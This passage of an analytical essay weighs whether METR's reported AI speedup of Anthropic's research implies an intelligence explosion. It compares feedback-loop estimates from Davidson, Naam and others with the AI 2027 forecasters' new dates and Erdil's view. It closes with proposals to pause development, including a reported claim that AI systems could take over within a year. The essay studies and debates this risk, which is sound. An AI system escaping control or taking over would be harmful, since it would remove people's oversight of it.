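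| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 32 | 17 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 100 | 50 |

If σ is 0.5, AI can never make overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast, which conflicts with a twofold speedup caused mostly by AI. The other three rows fit METR's finding about equally well today, but they end at overall speedups of 6, 17 and 50. A laboratory could not determine which of these three rows it is on from a measurement as imprecise as METR's.

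Even the strong bottleneck view could still be right if the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, since AI's share of 1.3 would fit comfortably in the top row.

No one has yet tested the loop with a fixed stock of chips, since Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. Davidson mentions the related worry that some algorithms help only at larger scale, but he counts METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as some evidence against this worry. Others can't easily judge how strong that evidence is because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

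Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about the returns at the last stage, where research effort turns into better AI. Part of the recent speedup came from reinforcement learning rather than extra effort, so progress was easier than he had expected. He argues that anyone who doubts AI caused the speedup has to raise their estimate of these returns instead, since something made progress faster.

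That argument is sound for the past year, but it may not apply to the next. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got a late and one-off gain from reinforcement learning, research effort was unusually productive for a while, and its productivity may now return to normal. A sceptic could accept that the returns were high in 2026 and still expect them to fall.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "still could go either way". He adds that even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, fully automated AI research would make it 2 to 3 times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

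He does not specify the baseline for that estimate. If he means 2 to 3 times the pace before AI helped, Anthropic has already achieved most of that speedup with people still directing the research. If he means 2 to 3 times today's pace, full automation would bring progress to about 4 to 6 times the old pace, close to Greenblatt's expectation of four or five years of progress in one year. On either reading, the research multiplier would be no more than about 11.

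### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in September, before METR's report. He wrote that on the best current data the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion.

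Naam bases his estimate on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the links around the loop multiply to more than 1, so his estimate puts the product at about 0.1 to 0.2 today. The nine economists who built the model also found the loops too weak at present in their own rough calculation, though they thought the loops were getting stronger.

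Naam supports the low figure with several kinds of evidence, which Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, condenses into four arguments:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should buy a smaller speedup in research.
- Accelerating progress would take exponentially more compute and money.
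- The rate of progress shows no sign of acceleration yet.

METR's report contradicts the last of these, at least for Anthropic. Naam's position was somewhat understandable given the public models, since a single large jump could explain most of the evidence from them. The report also weakens the argument from short tasks, because it suggests that the length of the pieces of work AI can handle is a poor guide to the size of the speedup.

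We can roughly estimate how much stronger the loop looks after METR's report. If the loop's strength *k* stays constant below 1, and staff and compute keep growing as before, feedback eventually multiplies the overall pace of progress by 1/(1 − *k*), as in the reactor example.

| Loop strength *k* | Overall speedup from feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam, low) | 1.11 |
| 0.2 (Naam, high) | 1.25 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 |
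| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A steady loop would need a strength of about 0.41 to produce the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's figures, which is two to four times the strength Naam estimated. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.23-fold and the loop's strength would be about 0.19, which is consistent with Naam's estimate.

METR's report suggests that Naam's number was too low, but the loop could still be less than half as strong as an explosion requires. The calculation doesn't rule out an explosion, because it assumes that the speedup has leveled off. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a speedup of 1.7 on its way to much higher ones. A burst of progress from the first really useful coding agents could also produce a speedup of 1.7 and then fade.

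The most important assumption is that the loop stays about as strong as when Naam measured it. Two of the model's builders, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, are much less confident about its numbers. In a July note, METR (2026) published their view that the estimates were "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They said the most uncertain link was how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. The Anthropic data later informed this link.

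Whitfill and Cunningham considered several reasons an acceleration might slow down and stop. Laboratories could run short of data, experiments, or the compute needed to train models and run AI researchers. AI could also become good at research without becoming much better at anything else. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam draws a stronger conclusion from the same model, but theirs seems to fit the data that existed in September better.

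Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next". Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, calls the case clear but dependent on many assumptions, and is agnostic.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a version of the argument that METR's report does not refute. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If spending has to keep rising faster than progress does, the acceleration will stop when the money runs out, unless better software makes AI researchers cheaper fast enough.

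Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view to Naam. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that AI went from poor to superhuman at mathematics within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He thinks AI research also offers such problems, and that much of it consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

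The comparison with mathematics is better evidence for early automation than for a hundredfold speedup. Noam Brown cautioned that even the best AI researcher in the world would have to wait for training runs.

### The AI 2027 forecasters' new dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a hurried update. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Kokotajlo thought at the time that there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

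They tried several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They now define its arrival roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
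| Extend the growing research uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their August model that match METR's speedup | February 2027 |

Most of these methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would shift several dates together, which makes the agreement less impressive. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd, also based on Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

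The February date deserves the least weight. If a model gave less than a 4 percent chance to what actually happened, the model may be sound and the event unlikely, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if the model is sound, but if it is wrong, those runs may have got the present right for reasons that won't hold in the future. The forecasters looked for a mistake in the model but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predictions moved later, because that figure implied slower growth than in most of the runs they had kept.

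The straight-line method is more informative about the dispute with Lambert. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, yet it still gives a date in 2027. These short timelines therefore don't depend on an explosion. Davidson makes the same distinction between short timelines and an explosion.

AI 2027 gives even a superhuman AI researcher a research multiplier of only 25, and reaching 100 depends on AI's judgement improving far beyond the best human's. METR's finding is evidence about the period before full automation, and provides almost no evidence about whether judgement can improve that much, or how much that would speed up research in a laboratory whose chips are already fully used.

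Ege Erdil, who had disputed AI 2027's claims about returns to research, remains more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Both consider this a fairly small difference. Their central expectations are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

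### Choosing to slow down

Every date in the forecasters' update assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they hope someone does. If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, they write, companies urgently need to pause or "pace" their most advanced work, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. They don't think companies are on track to make such an AI safe.

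Others have made similar proposals since the report. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Linch asks governments to consider pausing or pacing the leading laboratories and to develop ways to verify compliance. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

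A deliberate slowdown could keep the speedup below a hundredfold even if every technical assumption behind the extrapolation were correct. Chalmers thought that a decision not to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, and such a decision becomes more likely as more people believe the forecasts. Competition makes it less likely. Linch observes that each company sees its rivals as more reckless than itself and fears falling behind them if it stops using AI for research.

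An agreement to limit training runs would also make the forecasts harder to test. If laboratories made one in 2027 and progress then stayed at twice the old pace, Lambert and Naam would appear to have been right about friction and diminishing returns, but the agreement alone could explain the result. To tell the difference, an evaluator like METR would need to know how much compute and AI labour the laboratories had held back, and how productive their research was with what remained.
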